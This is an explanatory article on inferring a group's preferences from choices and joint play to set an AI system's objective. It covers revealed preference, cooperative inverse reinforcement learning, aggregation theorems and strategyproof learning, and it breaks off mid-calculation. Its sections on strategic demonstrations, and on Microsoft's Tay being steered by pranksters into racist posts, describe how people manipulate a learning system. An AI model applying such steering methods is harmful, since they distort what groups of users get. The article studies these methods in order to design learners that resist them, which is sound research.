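# Aligning an AI system to a group by inferring its preferences from choices and play

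## From one person's wishes to a group's choices

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what people want or value. Much of its theory concerns a single principal, the person on whose behalf the system acts. In single-user value alignment, the designer goes by that person's instructions, statements or behaviour. But a household robot, a news feed or a public chatbot acts for many people at once, and they rarely all want the same thing. One way to give such a system an objective is to infer each person's preferences from what they choose, how they play a game or what they click, and then combine those preferences into a single target. This approach joins two older lines of economics, one about inferring preferences from choices and the other about combining the preferences of different people.

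### Reading preferences off choices

An observer infers a revealed preference from what a person chooses or does, while the person reports a stated preference in words, ratings or answers. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the theory of revealed preference in 1938. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) explains its principle with a shopper. If she buys one basket of goods when another cost no more, she reveals a preference for the basket she bought. Samuelson's test of consistency, the weak axiom, rules out direct reversals, such as buying tea on Monday when coffee would have cost less and coffee on Tuesday when tea would have cost less. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the test to longer loops, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea.

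Samuelson and Houthakker assumed that the observer knew what the shopper would buy at every possible price. In 1967, Sydney Afriat worked instead with a finite list of purchases, which is all an observer has in practice. His theorem uses the idea of a utility function, which gives each option a number, higher for the options the person prefers. In the version given in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024), the purchases fit a shopper who maximises a continuous, increasing utility function if and only if they contain no cycle of revealed preferences with a strict preference in it. The observer can therefore treat the shopper as if she were maximising utility whenever her purchases are consistent in this sense.

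Krishnamurthy (2025) uses Afriat's theorem to work out what a radar is optimising, and points out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* that if a utility function fits the data, so does any increasing transformation of it. A utility of 2 for tea and 1 for coffee explains the same purchases as 200 for tea and 1 for coffee. An observer therefore ends up with a set of utility functions that are good enough to predict the next purchase but don't show how much the tea matters to the buyer.

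Evidence about people's preferences ranges from what they say to what they do. It starts with plain statements, such as ratings or survey answers, followed by hypothetical choices, which have no consequences. Next come choices with stakes, in which the person keeps, loses or hands over something real. Last are everyday actions, which people take without an experimenter in mind. The usual reason for trusting actions over statements is that people can give generous survey answers without spending any money.

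Conduct is also an imperfect guide to preference, because preference is only one of its causes. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, gives the example of a smart pantry that records its owner taking Doritos whenever they are available. The pantry's software would infer that the owner prefers Doritos, though the owner may prefer healthier food and be giving in to habit. The chapter also cites studies in which doctors' prescribing changed over the day as they tired.

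Some evidence is hard to place on this scale. When a company asks people which of two chatbot answers is better, their choice reports a judgement. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) class such comparisons as stated preferences. A click on a video is closer to an everyday action, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that many papers on recommender systems assume users find most rewarding whatever they are most likely to engage with.

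### Teaching a robot what one person wants

Inverse reinforcement learning applies Samuelson's idea to sequences of actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or action, and the machine learns behaviour that collects a high total. The inverse method starts from behaviour, often a recorded sequence of actions called a demonstration, and infers a reward function that would explain it. Usually many reward functions would explain the same behaviour. The method assumes that the person acted optimally or nearly so.

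Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, saw two flaws in applying inverse reinforcement learning directly to alignment. The first is that a robot that inferred a person's desire for coffee from their morning behaviour, and adopted their reward function, would try to get coffee for itself. The designer can easily correct this by making the robot's objective the human's reward, which the robot then has to estimate. The second flaw, that an efficient demonstration is often a poor lesson, is harder to correct. Someone who wants a robot to learn to make coffee would explain the steps and show it where the spare supplies are, and the robot might ask what a button does. None of this fits a model in which the human acts well while the robot watches.

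Their alternative is a two-player game, also called an assistance game, in which the human and the robot both receive the human's reward. The human knows a number θ that fixes the reward function, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over θ. At each step both see the state of the world, both act, and each sees what the other did, so the robot can revise its estimate. Because they share a reward, both benefit when the human teaches and the robot learns, so nobody has to program in either behavior.

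A small example shows the size of the incentive. A person and a robot make office supplies, and the person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person thinking only of this turn makes two staples. The robot infers that staples matter more and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person had made one of each, they would have lost 0.02 on their own turn, but the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

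In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. At the lower limit, making one of each now and 50 of each later is worth 51, the same as 92 staples worth 1 − θ each. A person who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were one half.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot learning to navigate a grid, with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. In the example they show, an expert demonstrator went straight to the place of highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that place was. A teaching demonstrator visited both of the good areas. Teaching beat expert demonstration on every measure they used, including how much reward the robot later missed. The demonstrators were programs, so the result shows that teaching would help but doesn't show how real people teach. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues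 (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later found a way to solve such games with much less computation and relaxed the requirement that the human be rational. This made larger problems solvable. In the solutions, the human again taught, and the robot did better for the human when it interpreted the behaviour as teaching.

### Noisy choices and the missing unit

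Real people slip, and one slip is enough to break Afriat's condition. Researchers in machine learning therefore tend to use a model of noisy choice, Boltzmann rationality, in which a person is likelier to take the better option without being certain to. With two options, the probability of choosing A over B is the logistic function of *b* times the difference in utility:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b\,[U(A) - U(B)]}}$$

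*U* is the person's utility and *b* measures how consistently the person acts on it. When *b* is zero, the person chooses at random, and when *b* is large, they almost always take the better option. In the grid simulation, the robot did best when it assumed a value in between. It learned nothing from a demonstration if it assumed random behaviour, while assuming perfect behaviour meant that too many reward functions predicted the same path.

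In this formula, unlike in Samuelson's approach, choice frequencies bear on the strength of a preference, but they cannot separate strength from consistency, because *b* and the utilities enter the formula only as a product. If *b* and the difference in utility are both 1, the probability of choosing A is 0.73. Doubling either one raises it to 0.88. An observer therefore cannot tell whether someone who takes A 88 times in 100 cares twice as much about the difference as someone who takes it 73 times, or is twice as consistent. More choices of the same kind will not help, because doubling *b* stretches every difference by the same factor.

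Reversing the sign of both leaves the choices unchanged too, so a person who reliably picks what they like least would look just like an ordinary person with the opposite tastes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that even a bias towards simpler explanations does not rule out such readings. They add that human error is often systematic. People react to how a choice is framed and misjudge small probabilities, and a single noise parameter captures neither.

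For one principal, the missing unit is harmless, because doubling all of a person's utilities doesn't change which option is best. The reversed sign would do real damage, but a person who can speak will soon say that the robot has brought the wrong thing.

### When a group needs one answer

A system with several principals needs a second step, an aggregation rule, to turn their preferences into one ranking, score or decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case of several humans with competing objectives to future work. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, observe that aggregation in AI development usually happens implicitly or not at all. A designer who pools everybody's clicks into one dataset and fits one model to it has chosen an aggregation rule, even if nobody discussed it.

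Samuelson's method can fail when it is applied to a group's pooled behaviour as if the group were one person. Economists tried treating households this way. According to Demuynck and Hjertstrand, household data often violate the consistency conditions that a single decision-maker would satisfy, and the field moved to models in which members have their own preferences and bargain. Voting shows how the inconsistency can arise. Suppose one person ranks three options A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

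A designer can sometimes avoid combining people's preferences. If each person can have a separate outcome, such as their own playlist or style of chatbot answer, the system can run single-user alignment for each of them. It needs an aggregation rule when everyone shares one outcome, such as a family holiday or a chatbot's default behaviour, or when there isn't enough of something for everyone. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, starts from a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and several friends who might like it. Only one can go, so the giver has to weigh them against each other.

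People's outcomes are also no longer separate when they care about what others receive. The Stanford chapter calls such concerns nosy preferences, and one of its examples is not wanting other people to see instructions for building a bomb. Personalisation cannot satisfy that wish, because the wish is about what other people see. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues nonetheless think AI developers are too quick to combine everyone's preferences into a single aggregate. They would rather have many AI systems, each following norms that the people concerned have agreed on for its role, than one powerful system that serves the combined preferences of humanity.

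When a group must settle on one answer, rankings alone are of limited use. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) restates the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem for groups choosing among three or more options. The theorem covers any rule that uses only each person's ranking and must produce a group ranking for every possible combination of them. No such rule can meet three conditions at once: it follows unanimous preferences, its ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and no single person dictates the result. Some rules give up one of these conditions. For example, the Borda count, which awards points by rank, gives up the second. The alternative is to use information about how strongly people feel.

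### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi took that way out in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), which looked at preferences over gambles as well as over sure outcomes. Choices among gambles, unlike ordinary purchases, fix the spacing of a person's utilities. If someone is indifferent between a strawberry and an even chance of a banana or a coconut, then the strawberry's utility for that person is halfway between those of the other two. The zero point and the unit stay arbitrary, much as they do for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

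Harsanyi's theorem has three premises. Each person's preferences over gambles obey expected utility theory, meaning that the person ranks gambles by their probability-weighted average utility. The group's ranking obeys expected utility theory as well. And if everybody finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the group, which also counts it as strictly better if it is better for somebody. It follows that the group ranks options by a weighted sum of individual utilities:

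$$W(x) = \sum_i w_i\,U_i(x)$$

where *i* runs over the people in the group and every weight *w* is positive. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, which later authors got round with proofs of their own.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, derive the sum using an example with fruit and a coin toss. Two people both like bananas best, at utility 1, and coconuts least, at 0. The first gives an apple utility *a*, and the second gives a strawberry utility *s*. In one gamble, heads gives the first person an apple and the second a strawberry, while tails gives each a coconut. In another, heads gives the first person an apple and the second a coconut, while tails gives the first a coconut and the second a strawberry. In both gambles, the first person has an even chance of an apple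 or a coconut, and the second has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Each person is therefore indifferent between the gambles, and by the third premise so is the group.

If two coconuts count as zero for the group, then the apple and strawberry together must be worth as much as the apple alone plus the strawberry alone. The apple alone is worth *a* times the apple-lover's weight, a constant equal to the value to the group of moving that person from a coconut to a banana while the other person keeps a coconut. The strawberry alone is worth *s* times the strawberry-lover's weight, which is defined in the same way.

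Neither person's choices among fruit reveal these weights. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) states that the theorem cannot guarantee equal weights, which would require giving meaning to the scale of each person's utility. Philosophers disagree about how the theorem relates to comparisons of utility between people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report John Broome's view that it presupposes such comparisons and Richard Jeffrey's view that it lets one derive them from a social ranking already judged fair. They side with Harsanyi and Jacob Nebel, who hold that it does neither. None of these positions helps a designer who has only individual choices to work from and is still trying to find a fair social ranking.

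For example, suppose a group of two people, Ann and Ben, has two options, A and B. Ann values A at 1 and B at 0. Ben values A at 0 and B at 0.6.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 1 | 0.6 |
| Ben, numbers doubled | 0 | 1.2 |
| Sum with Ben's numbers doubled | 1 | 1.2 |

The sum favours A. Doubling Ben's numbers makes B win, but it changes none of his choices, since he still prefers B to A and ranks every gamble between them the same way. Noisy choices do not settle the scale of his numbers either. Ben takes B about 77 times in 100 if the difference is 0.6 and his *b* is 2, and equally often if the difference is 1.2 and his *b* is 1. Multiplying his numbers by any factor above five thirds makes B win, and his recorded choices are compatible with all such factors.

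The missing assumption is comparability, which means that one scale can measure strength of preference across different people. Harsanyi distinguishes two kinds. Adding utilities requires comparing differences, such as how much more Ann gains from A than Ben gains from B. A rule that favours whoever is worst off requires comparing levels, since it has to identify that person. Harsanyi thought that people make such comparisons all the time, as with the concert ticket, by judging how someone with another person's tastes and history would feel. These judgements can be wrong, especially across cultures, but they are still meaningful. However, they rely on knowledge of people's minds and lives that a log of choices doesn't contain.

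Designers can put people's utilities on a common scale in several ways, and by choosing one they decide how much each person's wishes count. If everyone's utilities run from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best, Ann and Ben tie. If the model uses the same *b* for everyone, it assigns weaker preferences to an erratic person than to a steady one, so a tired or hurried user loses influence. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that one way of making utilities comparable leads to a weighted sum like Harsanyi's, and another leads to the Nash social welfare function, which multiplies people's gains. With multiplication, Ben's units don't matter, because doubling his gains doubles every product. But here both products are zero, so Ann and Ben tie again.

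Even a shared utility scale might measure the wrong thing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk discuss Amartya Sen's objection that utilities derived from choices between gambles may not measure well-being. If utility is the square root of well-being, two people with five units of well-being each have a total utility of 4.47. If one has ten units and the other has none, their total utility is 3.16, even though total well-being is the same.

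### Four assumptions

Setting a machine's objective from the behaviour of the group it serves requires four assumptions. One is that behaviour reflects preference. Habit and fatigue weaken that link, as does acting strategically to steer what the system will do. In a game, a player's best move also depends on what the others do, so an observer may have to assume that play has reached an equilibrium, where no player would gain by changing only their own behaviour.

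The people observed must also represent the group. Bachmann and colleagues point out that the people who label training data, often through crowdwork platforms, typically have no stake in the finished system. Even a perfect summary of the labellers' preferences could be a poor guide to anyone else's.

If an aggregation rule adds, averages or trades off the strengths of people's preferences, those strengths must be comparable from one person to another. A rule that only counts votes doesn't need such comparisons, but it treats a mild preference the same as a desperate one.

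Finally, the system's inferences must carry over to new situations. After its lesson, the robot on the grid started again from a random square, but it had learned little about the rest of the map from a demonstration that covered only the best spot. Human preferences also shift with context and over time, a difficulty the grid lacks. For that reason, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that preferences can serve as the target for a broad-purpose assistant, even one with a single user.

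## A robot that watches several people work

In a single-principal assistance game, the person and the robot share one reward, so the person gains by teaching the robot well. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, July 2020) gives the robot several principals who want different things. The robot watches the people act, infers what they want, and then acts to maximise the sum of their rewards. A second paper with the same main title (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, December 2020) develops a remedy for misleading demonstrations. Both papers consist of proofs and small simulations with programs as demonstrators, so they show what people would have reason to do without testing whether people do it.

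### Taking turns at the controls

The central example in the July paper is the "bandit apprentice" game, named after the multi-armed bandit, a textbook problem about a gambler who must find out which of several slot machines, or arms, pays best. In the new version, the people already know what each arm is worth to them, and the robot has to find out. People take turns operating the robot remotely. When someone pulls an arm, they get their own reward from it, and the robot sees which arm they pulled but not the reward. At some point the robot stops handing over the controls and pulls an arm itself, aiming for the highest average reward across the group.

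Averaging people's rewards requires a common scale, so Fickinger and colleagues assume that each person's rewards across all the arms add up to 1. Someone who likes only one arm therefore values it at 1, while someone who likes two arms equally values each at 0.5. The robot gives the first person's favourite twice the weight of either of the second person's, although the pulls don't show that the first person cares twice as much. The robot in the December paper adds up rewards that share an upper limit, which also assumes that different people's rewards are comparable.

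When a single principal always pulls their best arm, the robot can copy them and lose nothing. With two principals, copying can fail even if both are honest and never make mistakes. In an example from the December paper, two people, here called Lena and Raj, value three options as follows.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Raj | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

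Lena always pulls the left arm and Raj the right. The middle arm is worth most to the group, but the robot never sees anyone pull it. Fickinger and colleagues prove that for some groups, if a robot watches for a while and then commits to one arm, its shortfall grows in proportion to the length of the game. The robot would learn more from less reliable people, because someone who occasionally pulls their second-best arm shows that it is worth almost as much to them as their favorite.

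### Demonstrations as ballots

Lena and Raj do what they like best, but other people may not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already told designers to expect users to depart from expert behaviour to communicate better. When the robot has one principal, such a departure helps teach it what that person wants, as with the paperclips and staples. With several principals, the robot maximises the sum of their rewards, while each person cares about their own. A person can then depart from expert behaviour to make the robot give their wishes too much weight, and a robot that treats every departure as honest teaching will be misled.

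The problem is familiar from elections, where supporters of a hopeless candidate often do better to vote for their second choice. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that this problem is almost unavoidable. A procedure is straightforward if everyone always has a dominant action, meaning one that serves them best whatever the others do. Gibbard showed that a procedure without chance and with three or more possible outcomes is straightforward only if one person can dictate the outcome. In 1978 he extended the result to procedures that use chance.

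Fickinger and colleagues apply this to demonstrations. In a world with finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many demonstrations of a given length, so a demonstration works like a ballot and the robot's learning method like a voting rule. A method is therefore straightforward only if it restricts the robot to two possible courses of action, lets one person choose from a menu regardless of the others, or chooses at random among methods of these kinds. The proof assumes that the demonstration itself hardly matters to the person giving it.

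The theorem doesn't establish how often people will want to mislead the robot, or how hard it is to work out how. Economists also have two standard ways around it, which are to limit the preferences people may have or to let people make and receive payments. For example, they may allow only preferences with a single peak, where each person has one ideal point and likes outcomes less the further they lie from it. Fickinger and colleagues reject both approaches, since the reward functions of real tasks often have several peaks and their robot handles no money. The remaining hope was that the best misleading demonstration would take too long to compute.

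### Pulling an average

They tested this hope on a common form of inverse reinforcement learning that pools everyone's demonstrations. The method describes each demonstration by features, such as the number of steps on each kind of ground, and assumes people are noisily optimal. It then finds the reward function that makes the pooled demonstrations most likely. With that reward function, the robot's expected features equal the demonstrations' average features.

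Suppose three people show a robot what share of its day to spend in the garden instead of the house. Dana demonstrates 0.2 and Eli 0.4, both honestly, and Fay wants 0.6. If Fay is honest too, the average is 0.4. To bring the average of the three demonstrations to 0.6, Fay would have to demonstrate

$$3 \times 0.6 - (0.2 + 0.4) = 1.2$$

Nobody can spend more than the whole day in the garden, so Fay's best demonstration is 1.0. The average becomes 1.6 divided by 3, or about 0.53. Fay is now 0.07 away from what she wants instead of 0.2. Eli would have had exactly what he wanted but is now 0.13 away from it, and Dana's distance grows from 0.2 to 0.33.

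In a longer task, Fay would have to find a whole sequence of steps with the right features, which a computer can do quickly. Fickinger and colleagues reduced the search to a least-squares problem, which can be solved in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the task. In a simulation in their July paper, on a five-by-six grid, the incentive to mislead depended on how much the two demonstrators' preferences differed. The strategic demonstrator cared about two of three features. An honest demonstration was best when the other demonstrator cared about one of those two, but a misleading one did better when the other cared only about the third.

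Dana and Eli can exaggerate as well. In *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyzed the case where everyone who contributes to an average tries to pull it toward what they want. If they all want different things, then in equilibrium at most one person makes a contribution that isn't the lowest or highest allowed, and that person gets exactly what they want. Dana would demonstrate 0, Eli 0.2 and Fay 1, for an average of 0.4. Honest demonstrations would also average 0.4, but only because Eli's wish happens to equal the average wish. If the three wanted 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, honest demonstrations would average 0.6 and the equilibrium ones 0.5. A robot that looked at the individual demonstrations would also conclude that Dana never wants it in the garden and Fay wants it there all day. Li and colleagues note that people can reach this equilibrium without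 knowing each other's wishes, by taking turns to adjust their own contributions to everyone else's latest ones.

Some evidence suggests that people adapt their behaviour to what they think a system is learning from. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues had 750 people listen to songs on a purpose-built music player. Participants who were told that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes clicked those buttons 1.9 times as often as participants who were told that it mainly used listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half described acting strategically on the platforms they normally use, and some ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones. But each listener was shaping their own recommendations, so they had a reason to teach the system and nobody to compete with. The experiment therefore didn't test whether people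 would use their knowledge of a system against one another.

### Demonstrations with consequences

The remedy that Fickinger and colleagues propose relies on the fact that people often have to live with the results of their own demonstrations. If Fay works in the garden all day to sway the robot, she goes without whatever she would have got done in the house. The December paper has each person maximise

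$$\beta \, R(\text{own demonstration}) + R(\text{robot's behaviour})$$

where *R* is that person's reward function and the second term is an expected value if the robot's behaviour involves chance. The number β is the stake weight. It measures how much the results of a person's own demonstration matter to them compared with the results of what the robot does, and it has nothing to do with *b*, the consistency of noisy choices. The authors call a game collegial when people earn a large enough part of their reward through their own actions.

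Suppose rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M. If the stake weight exceeds M, honesty is a dominant strategy whatever learning method the robot uses. Anyone who demonstrates something other than a favourite gives up at least one unit of reward. Multiplied by the stake weight, that loss is greater than M, and the most they could gain from the robot in return is M.

This reasoning covers a single choice, such as pulling one arm. The paper's M caps the reward of one step. Over many steps, the robot's behaviour can be worth far more than M, while a person may still lose only one unit by lying. In a ten-step task with rewards of 0 or 1, a stake weight of 2 exceeds M, which is 1, but a person who loses 2 by lying could gain up to 10. For longer tasks, M must be the most that the robot's whole run could be worth.

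With real-valued rewards, a person can lose much less than one unit by lying. The stake weight then has to exceed M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between the best and second-best rewards of anyone in the group. For example, someone who values three options at 10, 9.9 and 0 can get the robot to choose the 9.9 option instead of the worthless one by pretending to like it best. They gain 9.9 and lose 0.1 times the stake weight, so they benefit from lying at a stake weight of 50 but not at 100, which is the bound here. Since two options can be almost equally good, no single stake weight is high enough for every possible group.

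Stakes still help below the bound. Fickinger and colleagues show this for plurality voting with three voters and three options, where a random draw breaks ties and each voter's utilities add up to 1. A voter can gain by voting dishonestly only when the other two split between that voter's second and third choices. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, which gives the voter an average utility of one third, while a vote for the second choice makes it win. Without stakes, switching helps whenever the second choice has a utility above one third, which holds for 1/3 of all possible utilities. With a stake weight of 1, switching also loses the voter the difference in utility between their first and second choices, so the share for which it helps falls to 1/9. For example, someone with utilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would gain 0.07 and lose 0.1 by switching, so they stay honest.

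For any stake weight β, the same calculation gives a manipulable share of 1/(3 + 6β), which is 1 in 63 when β is 10. The voters who would still switch at that weight barely prefer their first choice to their second, so the robot learns something only slightly false about them.

People have nothing at stake when they make a statement, so statements have a stake weight of zero. This isn't a problem when a robot has a single user, who would only be misleading their own robot. In a group, it is a reason to trust demonstrations that have consequences over what people say.

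### When the robot matters more than the work

In the July paper, the weight on people's demonstrations grows with the number of demonstrations and shrinks with the number of times the robot acts. If every demonstration and action counts equally, fifty demonstrations followed by one robot action give a stake weight of 50. The paper's guarantee of honesty applies to games like this, in which the robot acts once after each person has had many turns. If someone's best arm is worth 0.5 and their second-best is worth 0.4, then with more than 50 turns they do worse by pulling the best arm less than 90% of the time than by always pulling it.

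People mostly want the opposite from robots, a short lesson followed by long service. If three flatmates each cook for a week and a robot then plans their dinners for a year, the stake weight is 7/365, or about 0.02. In the plurality example, that would leave 32% of utilities manipulable, compared with 33% with no stakes. Fickinger and colleagues also ran a grid simulation with one strategic demonstrator and one who was always honest. The strategic demonstrator had an incentive to be honest only when the stake weight was above about 100, and the group's total reward then rose considerably. Designers can lengthen the lesson, but while people are in control, each of them acts on their own wishes rather than the group's.

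Some people also have less at stake in their own work than others. They lose less by wasting a week's work to exaggerate their preferences, so they have more freedom to steer the robot. Fickinger and colleagues raise a similar objection to schemes in which voters pay to express stronger preferences, because willingness to pay is a poor guide to how much people care when some are richer than others.

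Even if Lena and Raj honestly showed the robot their favourites, it would not learn about the middle arm, which suits the two of them best together. To learn more than people's favourites, the robot in the December paper works with them. It picks a person, the person chooses an option, and the robot gives them the reward only if they haven't chosen that option before. People who prefer to have good things sooner start with their favourite and work down, which reveals their whole ranking. A first choice scores 1, a second 1/2, a third 1/3 and so on. Half the time, the robot picks an option at random with equal odds for each. Otherwise, it picks one with probability proportional to its total score. Picking by score is equivalent to choosing a person at random and then choosing an option, with better odds for those the person ranks higher, so it is one of the lotteries that Gibbard's theorem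 permits.

The robot would choose the middle arm for Lena and Raj about 30% of the time, for an expected total of 0.66. This is better than the 0.6 from either favourite, but slightly worse than the 0.67 average from picking one of the three arms at random. The paper's worst-case guarantee is that, with *k* options, the best possible total is at most on the order of √(*k* log *k*) times what the robot achieves. This rules out little beyond the worst failures.

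### Microsoft's Tay

Fickinger and colleagues discuss the real case of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 to learn from conversations with users. Microsoft took it down 16 hours later, after pranksters had got it to post racist messages. Fickinger and colleagues find three problems in its design. Tay learned from people who knew they could manipulate it. Its makers wanted it to talk like a normal person, while its users wanted entertainment. And the users disagreed among themselves, which let the pranksters sway Tay through both the extremity and the number of their messages. Fickinger and colleagues compare the extreme messages to the exaggeration that works on a learner that matches averages. They add that the problem would not have occurred if Tay had read people's work accounts instead of anonymous ones, because people have more to lose by using profanity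 there.

Tay fits the theory only loosely. Many of its offensive posts came from users telling it to repeat after them, which need not involve learning anyone's preferences. The pranksters also enjoyed writing their messages, so they weren't giving anything up to influence Tay's later behaviour. Using a work account would have changed what they wrote by exposing them to an employer's judgement. But the stake weight multiplies a person's own reward for the kind of outcome the robot will later produce, and fear of a reprimand isn't part of that reward. The fear would have made Tay's input more polite without making it a more accurate record of what people want from a chatbot.

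### Rules that exaggeration cannot move

A designer who can't raise the stakes can change how the robot combines the demonstrations. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) shows that individuals can manipulate an average but not a median. The median of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 is 0.4, and it stays at 0.4 if Fay demonstrates 1.0 instead of 0.6. Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule this out, because Dana, Eli and Fay have single-peaked preferences about one number. Li and colleagues cite Hervé Moulin's 1980 proof that, in this setting, the only rules that give nobody a reason to misreport are the median and its variants, which add fixed votes.

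Medians run into trouble when a robot has to settle several connected questions. Suppose it divides its day among the garden, the kitchen and the laundry, and the three people want these shares:

| | Garden | Kitchen | Laundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Eli | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Fay | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Median | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The medians leave 40% of the day unassigned. If the robot scaled them up to fill the day, the garden's share would depend on what people demonstrated about the laundry, and *Collective intelligence through aggregation* proves that people can manipulate a rule with that kind of dependence. When questions are connected closely enough, no rule can meet the paper's conditions of consistency and equal treatment and also be immune to manipulation.

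Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, studied AI models that make many decisions for a group, assuming that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. They found that a designer can remove any gain from misreporting by holding a vote on each decision and counting only which side each person is on, or by drawing one person at random and following their wishes. Both methods ignore how strongly one person feels compared with another. Drawing lots between Lena and Raj would also never lead to the middle arm.

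*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines systems that learn from people's comparisons. It shows that, without further assumptions, any method that fully removes the incentive to misreport can leave a group of *k* people with as little as 1/*k* of the total reward they could have had. For a single user, *k* is 1, so this bound implies no loss.

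## Inferring each player's goals from joint play

Raj's earlier pulls didn't affect Lena's reward when she pulled an arm. But in much of what people do together, one person's actions affect what is best for another. A driver's best move at a junction depends on whether the other driver stops, and a cook's best next step depends on who is already at the stove. An observer who sees a driver wait can't tell whether the driver is patient or just expected the other car to go first.

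Inverse game theory infers players' payoffs from their joint behaviour. Payoffs are the numbers that each player receives for each combination of actions. When the players move through a series of changing situations, researchers usually call the problem multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning and the numbers rewards. In both cases, the observer has to assume that the players' behaviour forms an equilibrium, instead of treating each person as acting well alone.

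### Two hunters

Inference methods usually assume that the players are in a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which nobody would gain by changing only their own. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) shows that one such equilibrium reveals little about the players' goals. Its example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare. In the paper's version, each hunter gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare and nothing if they choose differently. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, because a hunter who switches alone gets nothing.

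Suppose an observer who doesn't know the payoffs sees both hunters go for stag. If this is an equilibrium, neither hunter would gain by being the only one to switch to hare. The observer learns nothing about what a hunter would get if the other one switched, or if both did. All the payoffs below fit what the observer saw. Each cell gives the first hunter's payoff, then the second's.

| | Both hunt stag | Only the first hunts stag | Only the second hunts stag | Both hunt hare |
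|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Stag always best | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| One hare at most | 2, 2 | −1, 2 | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |
| Hare pays 10 | 3, 3 | 9, 0 | 0, 9 | 10, 10 |

Freihaut and Ramponi use the rows "stag always best" and "one hare at most" to show that the observer can mistake what kind of game the hunters are playing. If stag is always best, the hunters have nothing to coordinate. If it is disastrous for both to hunt hare, they could also settle into an equilibrium where exactly one hunts hare.

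The last row shows a more serious problem for anyone who wants to serve the group. Both hunting stag is still an equilibrium, since a hunter who switches alone drops from 3 to 0, but both would be far better off if they both hunted hare. They may be stuck in a coordination failure, and a robot that responded by helping them find stags would keep them there. Samuelson's shopper reveals a preference because she could have bought the other basket, but neither hunter could have chosen for both of them to hunt hare, so their choices don't reveal how they rank that outcome. If they could speak to the robot, they could tell it which outcome they prefer.

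Some payoffs fit any behaviour. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* that if every payoff is zero, every way of playing is an equilibrium. Freihaut and Ramponi suggest accepting only payoffs that fit all the equilibria of the true game, but an observer typically sees one equilibrium and cannot list the rest.

### What noise adds

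A quantal response equilibrium is the noisy version of a Nash equilibrium. Each player chooses by the same logistic formula as a noisy individual, with payoffs averaged over what the other players actually do. Every action occurs sometimes, so the hunters' occasional hare hunts reveal information that perfect play would not.

In Freihaut and Ramponi's example, the original payoffs apply, and the consistency *b* is 0.5 for the first hunter and 1 for the second. In equilibrium, the first hunts stag 78% of the time and the second 89%. Suppose the observer knows both values of *b* and that the hunters have the same payoffs. Each hunter gets *A* when both hunt stag and *D* when both hunt hare. When they choose differently, the one hunting hare gets *B* and the one hunting stag gets *C*. The first hunter's partner hunts stag 89% of the time, so the left-hand side of the first line below is the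 first hunter's average advantage from hunting stag rather than hare. The right-hand side is the advantage at which someone with a *b* of 0.5 would hunt stag 78% of the time. The second line is the corresponding equation for the second hunter.

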